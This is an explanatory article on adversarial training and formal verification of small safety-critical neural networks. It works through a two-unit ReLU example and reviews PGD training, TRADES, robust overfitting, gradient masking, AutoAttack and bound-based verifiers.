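# Adversarial training and formal verification for small safety-critical neural networks

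## What does it mean for a small safety-critical network to be robust?

A change to an input so slight that a person would ignore it can flip a neural network's output. Adversarial training and formal verification are two techniques for dealing with this weakness. In adversarial training, engineers alter training inputs to make the network fail, and teach it the right output for the altered inputs. In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes a trained network and a precise rule, and tries either to prove that no input in a stated set breaks the rule or to find one that does. Such proofs are far easier to obtain for small networks than for large ones, and much of the interest in them comes from engineers who want to put small networks into aircraft, controllers and medical devices.

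Those are safety-critical uses, meaning that a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Software for such uses had to meet high standards long before neural networks arrived. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) gives aircraft software as the prime example. Testing and review account for more than half of its development cost, and since the 2010s manufacturers can also offer certification authorities mathematical proofs about the program. One proof tool, Astrée, checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms.

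A neural network fits badly into this regime. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, nobody wrote its behaviour down line by line, so engineers can't check it by code review or hand-written proof. They can still test it, but each test covers only one input, which is why Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) call standard testing fundamentally insufficient where errors are intolerable, in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

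### The network, its margin and its size

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. It computes the output through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the result. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. The most common fixed function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

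A toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is enough to show most of what follows. It has two ReLU units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Here h1 is the score for label A and h2 is the score for label B, and the network picks the label with the higher score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so a positive margin means the network is right. If A is correct, the margin is m = h1 − h2. At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.

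This toy has four weights. For real networks a useful yardstick comes from the annual competition in which research groups run their verifiers on the same problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the size of each network, among them these:

| Network | Task | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
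| LSNC-ReLU | keeping a simulated quadrotor stable | 6 | 275 |
| ACAS Xu | turn advice to keep aircraft from colliding | 5 | about 13,000 |
| Collins RUL | estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | about 150,000 | 138 million |

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same sizes a year later. By this measure, a small network has at most a few hundred thousand parameters. VGGNet16, an old image classifier, is far larger. The number of inputs also matters, because each one is another value that an attacker or a faulty sensor can change.

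### Robust against what?

A claim that a network is robust must specify which input changes the network can withstand. The set of altered inputs under consideration is called the perturbation set. It usually contains every input that can be made by changing each value of the original by at most ε (epsilon). For the toy network, this set is a square with sides of length 2ε centered on the original input. For an image, it is a box with one dimension per pixel value.

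*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives one rationale for choosing the perturbation bound ε. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. For a physical sensor, the rated measurement error could set ε in the same way. In practice ε is a choice, and the strength of a robustness claim depends on it.

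With these pieces the definition is short. A network is robust at an input x₀ if

m(x) > 0 for every x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε.

An input in that set with a margin of zero or less is an adversarial example, one altered slightly and deliberately to make the network give a wrong answer.

An attacker can look for one using the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin changes with each input. Near (1, 0.5) both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. Changing x1 has no effect on the margin, but lowering x2 by some amount reduces it by twice that amount. The attacker therefore leaves x1 alone and lowers x2 by the full ε, which reduces the margin from 1 to 1 − 2ε.

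With ε = 0.6, this step reaches (1, −0.1), where the scores are 0.9 and 1.1 and the margin is −0.2. The network now picks label B, so it is not robust at this ε. With ε = 0.45, the same step reaches only (1, 0.05), where the margin is 0.1. The attack fails, but it tests only one point in the square. Proving that the network is robust at this ε requires bounds on the margin that hold for every input in the square.

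Random testing would have done worse than the gradient. With ε = 0.6, the failing points form a strip along the bottom edge of the square, where x2 is zero or less. The strip covers one twelfth of the area, so a random point would get a correct answer eleven times out of twelve. In a network with hundreds of inputs instead of two, the failing region can be such a small fraction of the whole that random draws almost never land in it.

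### How researchers found the weakness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported hidden failures of this kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the inputs that cause them adversarial examples. For a given image, they used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. This worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. One set of unrelated photographs, with changes hardly visible to the eye, all came out as "ostrich". These results contradicted the usual assumption that a good image classifier is at least reliable on images very close to its training images.

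In their tests on handwritten digits, one small network made no errors on its training images. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so ordinary noise tests could have missed this weakness. Some adversarial examples made against one digit network also fooled a similar one, at a rate of 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

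Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Researchers had first suspected the networks' nonlinearity. In a weighted sum over n inputs, where the weights have average magnitude w, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction its weight favours moves the sum by ε·w·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. The toy network has two inputs and needs an ε of 0.5 before its margin reaches zero, whereas an MNIST digit image has 784 inputs.

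The argument also led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. It takes the same step used above on the toy network, but raises the training error instead of lowering the margin. With ε = 0.25 on digit images, the change is visible but the digits are still easy to read. One such step per image made a network misclassify 89.4% of them. Its average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6%, so its confidence scores did not reveal the errors.

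### Around one input, or over a whole region

Everything so far concerns local robustness, the behaviour of a network around one input. Katz and colleagues name two drawbacks. First, a result at one point may not hold at the infinitely many points that nobody checked. Second, the right ε varies between inputs. It should be large far from any boundary where the label ought to change, but even a tiny ε may be acceptable close to one.

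Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust when its label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, even if that label is wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measures the margin from the true label, as the definition above does, so the label must also be correct.

A property is a precise rule of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition", and a counterexample is an input that breaks it. Local robustness is the special case where the set surrounds a test input. A safety property can instead cover a range of physical conditions that isn't centred on any test input. For the toy network, such a rule might be that the network must choose A whenever x1 is between 0 and 5 and x2 is between 0.1 and 5. The correct answer comes from an engineer's knowledge of the task instead of a labelled example. The collision-avoidance networks and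 the maintenance estimator in the table have rules like this.

The cersyve problem set in the 2026 competition covers control tasks described by two to six quantities. Ladner and colleagues report that the input set for these problems is the entire bounded state space. One of the two conditions requires a system that starts inside the certified safe set to stay inside it.

For a safety case, the regional property is plainly more useful because it covers conditions and not just samples. However, it tends to be harder to prove as the set gets wider, and someone has to be able to write the rule. That is feasible when the inputs are distances and speeds, but nobody can specify in pixel values what makes an image show a stop sign. Local robustness needs no such rule and makes sense for any classifier, which helps explain why so much research on image networks is limited to it.

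### No attack succeeded, or no attack exists

For either kind of property, a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by building networks in which attacks fail although counterexamples exist. They picked inputs inside the perturbation set and trained each network to misclassify them while resisting attack everywhere else. They trained the wrong label to win only narrowly at these inputs, because a larger lead made them easier for attacks to find. Then they ran a stronger attack and discarded every case in which it succeeded. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks that none of their attacks had found.

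The experiment shows that a failed attack does not prove a network is robust. However, these networks are artificial, and the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training leaves such pockets.

Researchers therefore use two measures. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the classification is correct over the whole perturbation set. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack might find more failures. If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, certified accuracy is a lower bound, since the verifier may run out of time on an input that is in fact safe.

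Adversarial training makes a network more robust, while verification shows whether it is robust for a stated property and set of inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked digits, its error under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Verification could not have produced this large gain because it doesn't change the network's weights. But the 17.9% was measured against one attack, and a stronger one might raise the error again.

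## How does adversarial training work?

Goodfellow and colleagues started from one attack and trained their digit network against it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started by defining what a network should achieve against every allowed change, then looked for an attack strong enough to train it for that goal.

The goal is a min-max objective. Training should choose the weights θ that

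minimise the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ].

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and S is the perturbation set, the set of allowed changes δ to x. The loss L grows as the network's output gets worse. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y), without δ. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful allowed change to one input. The engineer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

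### A linear example

A classifier that only takes a weighted sum of its inputs shows what the inner maximum does to training. An attacker can lower its margin by ε times the absolute value of each weight, so

worst-case margin = margin − ε × (sum of the absolute weights).

Take ε = 0.2. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on a single feature whose value is 1. Classifier B puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features whose value is 0.1. With the common loss log(1 + e^−margin), the two compare as follows:

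| | Margin | Sum of absolute weights | Worst-case margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 10 | −1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

Ordinary training favours neither A nor B, but adversarial training strongly favours A, because B gives the wrong answer once an attacker has shifted its hundred features.

If one classifier is trained on all 101 features, ordinary training raises every weight, because every feature points towards the right label. Under attack, the strong feature still has a value of at least 0.8, but a weak feature can fall from 0.1 to −0.1, where it points to the wrong label. Any positive weight on a weak feature then lowers the worst-case margin. A negative weight also lowers it, because the attacker can raise the feature to 0.3. Adversarial training therefore drives the weights on the weak features to zero and produces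 a classifier like A.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, even when it works exactly as intended, because the weak features carried real evidence. If the strong feature is misleading on a few per cent of inputs, a classifier that also uses the weak ones might get those inputs right, while A can't.

### The algorithm, step by step

For a linear classifier, one step along the sign of the gradient reaches the exact worst case, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a ReLU network the gradient changes whenever a unit switches on or off, and one long step can miss. Mądry and colleagues therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the training loop in pseudocode. For each training input it does the following:

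1. Start at the input itself or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each input value, and move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
3. Project the result back into the set: if a value has moved further than ε from the original, put it back at the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k steps are done.
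5. Update the weights to lower the loss at the altered input, keeping the original correct label.

The toy network from the previous section illustrates this, with the same input (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.6. Suppose the random start is (1.3, 0.4) and α is 0.25. The margin is still 2·x2, so each step lowers only x2. The first step lowers it to 0.15 and the second to −0.1. A third would lower it to −0.35, which is outside the square, so projection returns x2 to −0.1. At (1.3, −0.1) the margin is −0.2 and the network picks B.

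The weight update raises this margin fastest by adding a multiple of the attacked input to the weights of h1, the score for A, and subtracting the same multiple from those of h2, the score for B. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights of h1 go from (1, 1) to (1.13, 0.99) and those of h2 from (1, −1) to (0.87, −0.99). The margin at the attacked point rises from −0.2 to 0.14.

But the network still isn't robust. The worst point in the square has moved to the corner (0.4, −0.1), where the margin is about −0.09. The loop runs a fresh attack before every update because adversarial examples generated against an earlier version of the network would soon be out of date.

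Mądry and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect step 5 to work. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, but ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They therefore relied on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

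Each attack step needs a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. The weight update needs one more of each, so an update with k attack steps takes k + 1 passes of each kind, compared with one in ordinary training. This can lengthen training from hours to days for a large image network, but it makes little difference for a network with a few thousand weights.

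### What it achieved in 2017

Mądry and colleagues first tested a small digit-recognition network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and a layer of 1,024 units. They set ε to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and trained the network using 40 attack steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, the same network correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test digits but only 6.4% after a one-step attack.

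Their second test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. There ε was 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and training took 7 steps of 2. These were the accuracies after adversarial training, against attackers with full access to the network:

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
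| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

On digits, the strongest attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10 it took 20 steps.

The result for digits was a large advance. On photographs, the network still misclassified more than half the images under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images was well below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. Accuracy in both columns also falls as the attack gets stronger, and attacks stronger than those in the table might reduce it further.

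To find out how much higher the loss could go, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist, like the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted.

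When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit-recognition networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. An ε that suits a larger network can be too large for a small one, so the engineer may have to lower ε or add units.

### The one-step shortcut and its collapse

Most of the computation goes into the k attack steps, so researchers have repeatedly tried to use only one. Wong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, again with ε at 8/255. They checked every trained network with a strong attack, PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

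One-step adversarial training from the unaltered image produced a network with 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting the step from a random point in the perturbation set raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and also making the step slightly longer raised it to 46.06%. Doubling the original step length to 16 reduced accuracy under PGD to zero again. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

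Catastrophic overfitting happens suddenly. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack dropped abruptly around the thirteenth pass through the training data. Accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped at the same time, so an engineer who tracked only that accuracy would have seen a large improvement.

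*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking. Training settles on weights for which the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to harmful inputs, so the one-step attack produces harmless examples. The training loss falls even though adversarial examples still exist.

There are many fixes for this collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists learned starting points, starting points remembered from earlier in training, larger noise without projection, and a penalty that keeps the gradients at clean and attacked inputs similar. The problem remains, though, and *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, still uses plain one-step training as the baseline for checking whether a method avoids it.

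One-step training with a random start was slightly less effective than PGD training in Wong and colleagues' experiments, although they concluded that it was as effective. With the same speed-ups, 7-step PGD training reached 50.69% accuracy under attack, between four and five points more than their best one-step network, and took 69 minutes instead of 12. On a small sensor network the time saved would be trivial, so there is little reason to accept one-step training's lower accuracy or its risk of collapse.

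### Defences that only hid the gradient

Gradient masking can also come from the design of a defence. Suppose an engineer rounds each input of the toy network to the nearest 0.1. The output then changes only where a rounded value jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails even though the network still mislabels the adversarial input (1, −0.1).

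An attacker can get around the rounding by running the network with it but computing the gradient as if it weren't there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this idea into a general attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Against defences that transform the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations. Against defences that run the input through a long internal loop, where gradients shrink towards zero or grow very large, they rewrote the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

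Athalye and colleagues then tried these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers who know the whole network, but offered no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable. Staying within the perturbation limits that each defence's designers had set, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, and reduced four of them to 0% accuracy.

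The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The best argument for choosing it over other defences without proofs is still that the claims made for it held up against determined attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an engineer can easily check for. One is that a one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack. Another is that an attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can. Random sampling may also find failures that the gradient attack missed. Finally, some attacks may still fail even when ε is large enough to let the attacker replace the input entirely.

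These checks depend on how carefully each research group runs them, which made results from different groups hard to compare. Croce and Hein proposed a fixed test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD, a method named FAB that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. Using varied attacks matters because Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the four failed badly, while at least one always worked well.

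AutoAttack became the standard robustness test for image classifiers. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack still measures empirical robust accuracy, so its figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Even so, people in the field now expect more from a supplier than accuracy under a home-made attack.

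### Trading accuracy for robustness

PGD training puts all its weight on the attacked inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

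minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the maximum of L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in the perturbation set ].

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original input and f(x′) is its output for an altered one. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any change in the output, whether or not the original answer was right, so it needs no label. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. TRADES also uses PGD as its attack, but starts it from a slightly shifted copy of x, because at x itself the two outputs are equal and the gradient is zero.

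With a medium-sized image network on CIFAR-10, ε at about 8 out of 255 and a 20-step attack, turning the dial gave these average results:

| 1/λ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the setting increases, each added point of robustness comes with a larger loss of accuracy on clean images. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by a little over 5. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, the same range of settings raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the digit task is easier.

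The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in at least one artificial case. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust, because its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

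In the stripes example, changing the input by ε changes the correct answer, so a network that gave the same answer would be wrong. Part of the accuracy loss on a real task may likewise come from an ε that is too large for the task, which a smaller ε would avoid. In the linear example, accuracy is lost because some useful evidence is fragile, and no training method can recover that accuracy while the attacker can still reverse the evidence.

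### Knowing when to stop

Some of the apparent progress since 2017 came simply from stopping training before the network overfit. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and measured the error on attacked test images throughout. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each weight update. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

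Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, engineers usually train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling or level off. Under adversarial training, this practice raised robust error by eight points. Robust error also rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on photographs of house numbers and from 62.7% to 85.5% on the large ImageNet collection.

Robust overfitting is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting. It builds up gradually and affects PGD training and TRADES as well as the one-step method.

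The remedy is to stop training early. With early stopping, plain PGD training's 43.2% matches the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES, which also came from a network saved early in training. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering or mixing training images, but none beat early stopping on its own. Adding unlabelled data sometimes did, though the results fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next.

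They used the test set to choose when to stop training, which makes the reported figure somewhat optimistic. An engineer building a real system would set aside separate validation data, attack the network on it after every training pass, keep the version that performs best, and use the test set only once, at the end.

### When a robot pays the price

A few points of accuracy on a photograph benchmark have no obvious physical meaning. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured the cost on a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. The person switches it on and off with gestures, which a camera network recognises. The researchers trained the last few layers of that network on 1,825 images with the one-step attack, and then ran the robot through seven scenarios:

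| ε in training (out of 255) | Accuracy on clean images | Misread gestures that switched the robot on or off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

Adversarial training against pixel changes of 2 out of 255, which are invisible to a person, made the robot unreliable. Training against changes of 1 out of 255 lowered validation accuracy by more than five points but made no difference to how the robot performed on the floor.

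A second network on the same robot turned 541 laser distance readings into motor commands. It had to obey the rule that the robot must never drive forward when something is right in front of it. The researchers enforced this rule with a stricter relative of adversarial training that uses proved bounds instead of attacks. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while the protected networks completed five, four and none as the rule became stricter. But they were immune to an attack that could make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead.

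The gesture result comes from one robot, a small data set and the weakest form of adversarial training, applied to only part of the network, so better methods might change it. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to test this, using larger networks, newer architectures, smoother substitutes for the ReLU and improved training procedures.

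One task was steering a simulated car from camera images, starting from a network with 440,000 parameters. Most of the ordinary models completed all 200 runs in the summer and winter conditions they had been trained on. No model trained with a large ε could drive safely. Adversarial training also caused more crashes in autumn scenes, which the training data didn't include, so robustness to small pixel changes didn't carry over to a change of season.

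Overall, they concluded that the accuracy lost still outweighed the robustness gained by an order of magnitude. One of their own results does not fit this well. On the gesture task, a very large network trained at ε = 8, with deliberate disturbances to both its weights and its inputs, reached 88.9% on new images and 89.7% on attacked validation images. The most accurate ordinary model scored 94.1% and 0.8%. A loss of five points looks small for that much robustness, but the network has 304 million parameters, and the 89.7% comes from a multi-step gradient attack instead of AutoAttack.

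Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on whether anyone will tamper with the system's inputs. If nobody does, the lost accuracy does harm on every run, and robustness helps only when noise or a fault produces something close to the worst case. If attackers can reach the system, they will look for the worst case, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety.

### Tables and sensor readings

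Most of this evidence concerns images. The inputs to a controller or a maintenance estimator are quantities in different units, and a single ε for metres, degrees and seconds makes no sense, so the engineer has to give each input its own limit, εᵢ. The algorithm barely changes. Steps and projection use εᵢ for input i, and the worst-case margin of a linear classifier becomes the unperturbed margin minus the sum of εᵢ·|wᵢ|.

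Some combinations of values also can't occur, such as years of employment that exceed a person's age, so testing on them isn't useful. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) therefore uses an attack that keeps altered records within constraints worked out from the data. The paper compares fully connected networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. The kernel machines were more robust on phishing and bank marketing data, but the neural network was clearly more robust on a third data set, Adult. Since the results were split across only three data sets, it seems worth testing both model families for each task.

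When features are yes-or-no facts, an attack can't change them by small steps and has to flip their values. *DeepTrust* (2025) adapts adversarial training to such features for detecting Android malware. To save time, it builds on "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass both to change the input and to update the weights.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports strong results for a neural network that predicts defaults on peer-to-peer loans. After training on one-step or PGD attacks, the network had an ROC AUC between 0.952 and 0.959 on test data altered by the same kinds of attack. ROC AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

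The logistic regression results in the same experiments are a reason for caution. The model's AUC was 0.904 when its training and test data were both clean, but about 0.947 when both were under attack. A true worst-case attack on a finished logistic regression model can only lower its AUC, because the attack moves every score in the wrong direction.

Label leaking, which Mądry and colleagues also describe in one-step training, is one possible explanation. The attack uses the correct label to decide whether to raise or lower each input value, so the alteration can reveal the label to a model that has trained on similar alterations. Running a new attack on the finished model and comparing its score under attack with its score on clean data would show whether that happened here.

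## How does formal verification prove a property of a network?

At ε = 0.45, the gradient attack on the toy network failed, leaving a margin of 0.1. A verifier has to cover the whole square, and it does this by searching for a failure:

find x1 between 0.55 and 1.45, and x2 between 0.05 and 0.95, such that m ≤ 0.

The verification query is whether any input in a specified set makes the network violate the property. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for that set. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it runs out of time, or its method is too imprecise to settle the question, the query stays undecided.

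The competition's specification files have the same form. As Ladner and colleagues explain, each file describes a counterexample, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means the property holds. With ten labels instead of two, the file describes an input for which at least one of the nine wrong labels scores higher than the correct one.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similarly quick way to check a proof. When two tools give conflicting results in the competition, the organisers therefore require the failing input from the tool that reported a failure. Several verifiers also start with an attack such as PGD, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove the property.

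No tool can settle every such question for programs in general. Urban and Miné trace this to Rice's theorem, a basic result about what computers can decide. Every verification tool must give up full automation, handle only some programs, or leave some correct programs unproved. A ReLU network is simpler than most programs because it has no loops and each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and standard methods can find its minimum.

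A verifier could therefore check every combination of states. The toy network has four combinations, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰). Practical methods examine only a tiny fraction of them.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. For the toy network at ε = 0.45:

x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 2.4, so h1 does too.

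x1 − x2 lies between −0.4 and 1.4, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.4.

m = h1 − h2 ≥ 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8.

This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the property, because a margin of −0.8 would be a failure. The true minimum is 0.1. The bound is much lower because the calculation combines the lowest h1, which occurs when x1 is 0.55, with the highest h2, which occurs when x1 is 1.45. The input x1 can't have both values at once, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for h1 and h2 depending on the same input.

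Interval analysis is much older than neural network verification. Urban and Miné describe it as one of the abstractions used in abstract interpretation, a theory from the late 1970s that also underlies Astrée, a checker for aircraft software. Such tools consider every behaviour that could occur and possibly some that can't, so anything they prove is true, but they can raise false alarms such as the −0.8.

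For a general ε, the interval bound on the toy network is 1 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. Intervals can therefore prove robustness only for ε below 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5. In a deeper network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps each bound as an expression in the inputs for as long as possible, so that shared terms can cancel. The obstacle is the ReLU, which isn't linear. Let z be the number that enters a unit, h the number that leaves it, and l and u the lower and upper limits on z. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. Only a unit with l < 0 < u is undecided, and for such a unit the verifier replaces the ReLU with two straight lines:

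h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

h ≥ α·z, for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line runs from height 0 at z = l to height u at z = u. The ReLU meets it at both ends and lies below it in between.

In the toy network, the first unit is always on, so h1 = x1 + x2 exactly. The second is undecided, with l = −0.4 and u = 1.4. The margin subtracts h2, so its lower bound needs the upper line:

h2 ≤ 1.4·(x1 − x2 + 0.4)/1.8

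m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 1.4·(x1 − x2 + 0.4)/1.8 = (2·x1 + 16·x2 − 2.8)/9.

Both inputs now have positive weights, so the lowest value is at the corner (0.55, 0.05), where the bound is (1.1 + 0.8 − 2.8)/9 = −0.1. Most of the dependence on x1 has cancelled, and the bound has improved from −0.8 to −0.1, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove the property. At that corner h2 is 0.5, but the line allows 0.7, and the extra 0.2 turns a true margin of 0.1 into −0.1.

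At ε = 0.4 the relaxation is enough on its own. The table compares the lower bounds from each method with the true minimum:

| ε | Intervals | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 |

At ε = 0.2 both units are always on, so the relaxation is exact. Once the second unit is undecided, the relaxed bound is 1.25 − 3ε, which is positive for ε below about 0.417. Both methods give negative bounds at ε = 0.45, where the network is robust, and at ε = 0.6, where it isn't, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

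In a deeper network, the verifier first computes l and u for every unit by bounding the earlier layers. It then works backwards from the margin, layer by layer, replacing each undecided ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the unit's weight in the expression. At the input layer, the bound is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute.

The slope α of the lower line can be anything between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the line is exact wherever the unit is off, and with α = 1 it is exact wherever the unit is on. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope in this range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, whereas an attack is useful only if it finds a good solution.

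### Branch and bound

The relaxed bound at ε = 0.45 fails because of one undecided unit. To fix this, the verifier splits the query into two cases according to the sign of x1 − x2 and bounds the margin in each.

If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the second unit is on. Then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.

If x1 − x2 < 0, the unit is off, so h2 = 0 and m = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6.

Every input in the square falls into one of the two cases, and the margin is positive in both. The toy network is therefore robust at (1, 0.5) for ε = 0.45.

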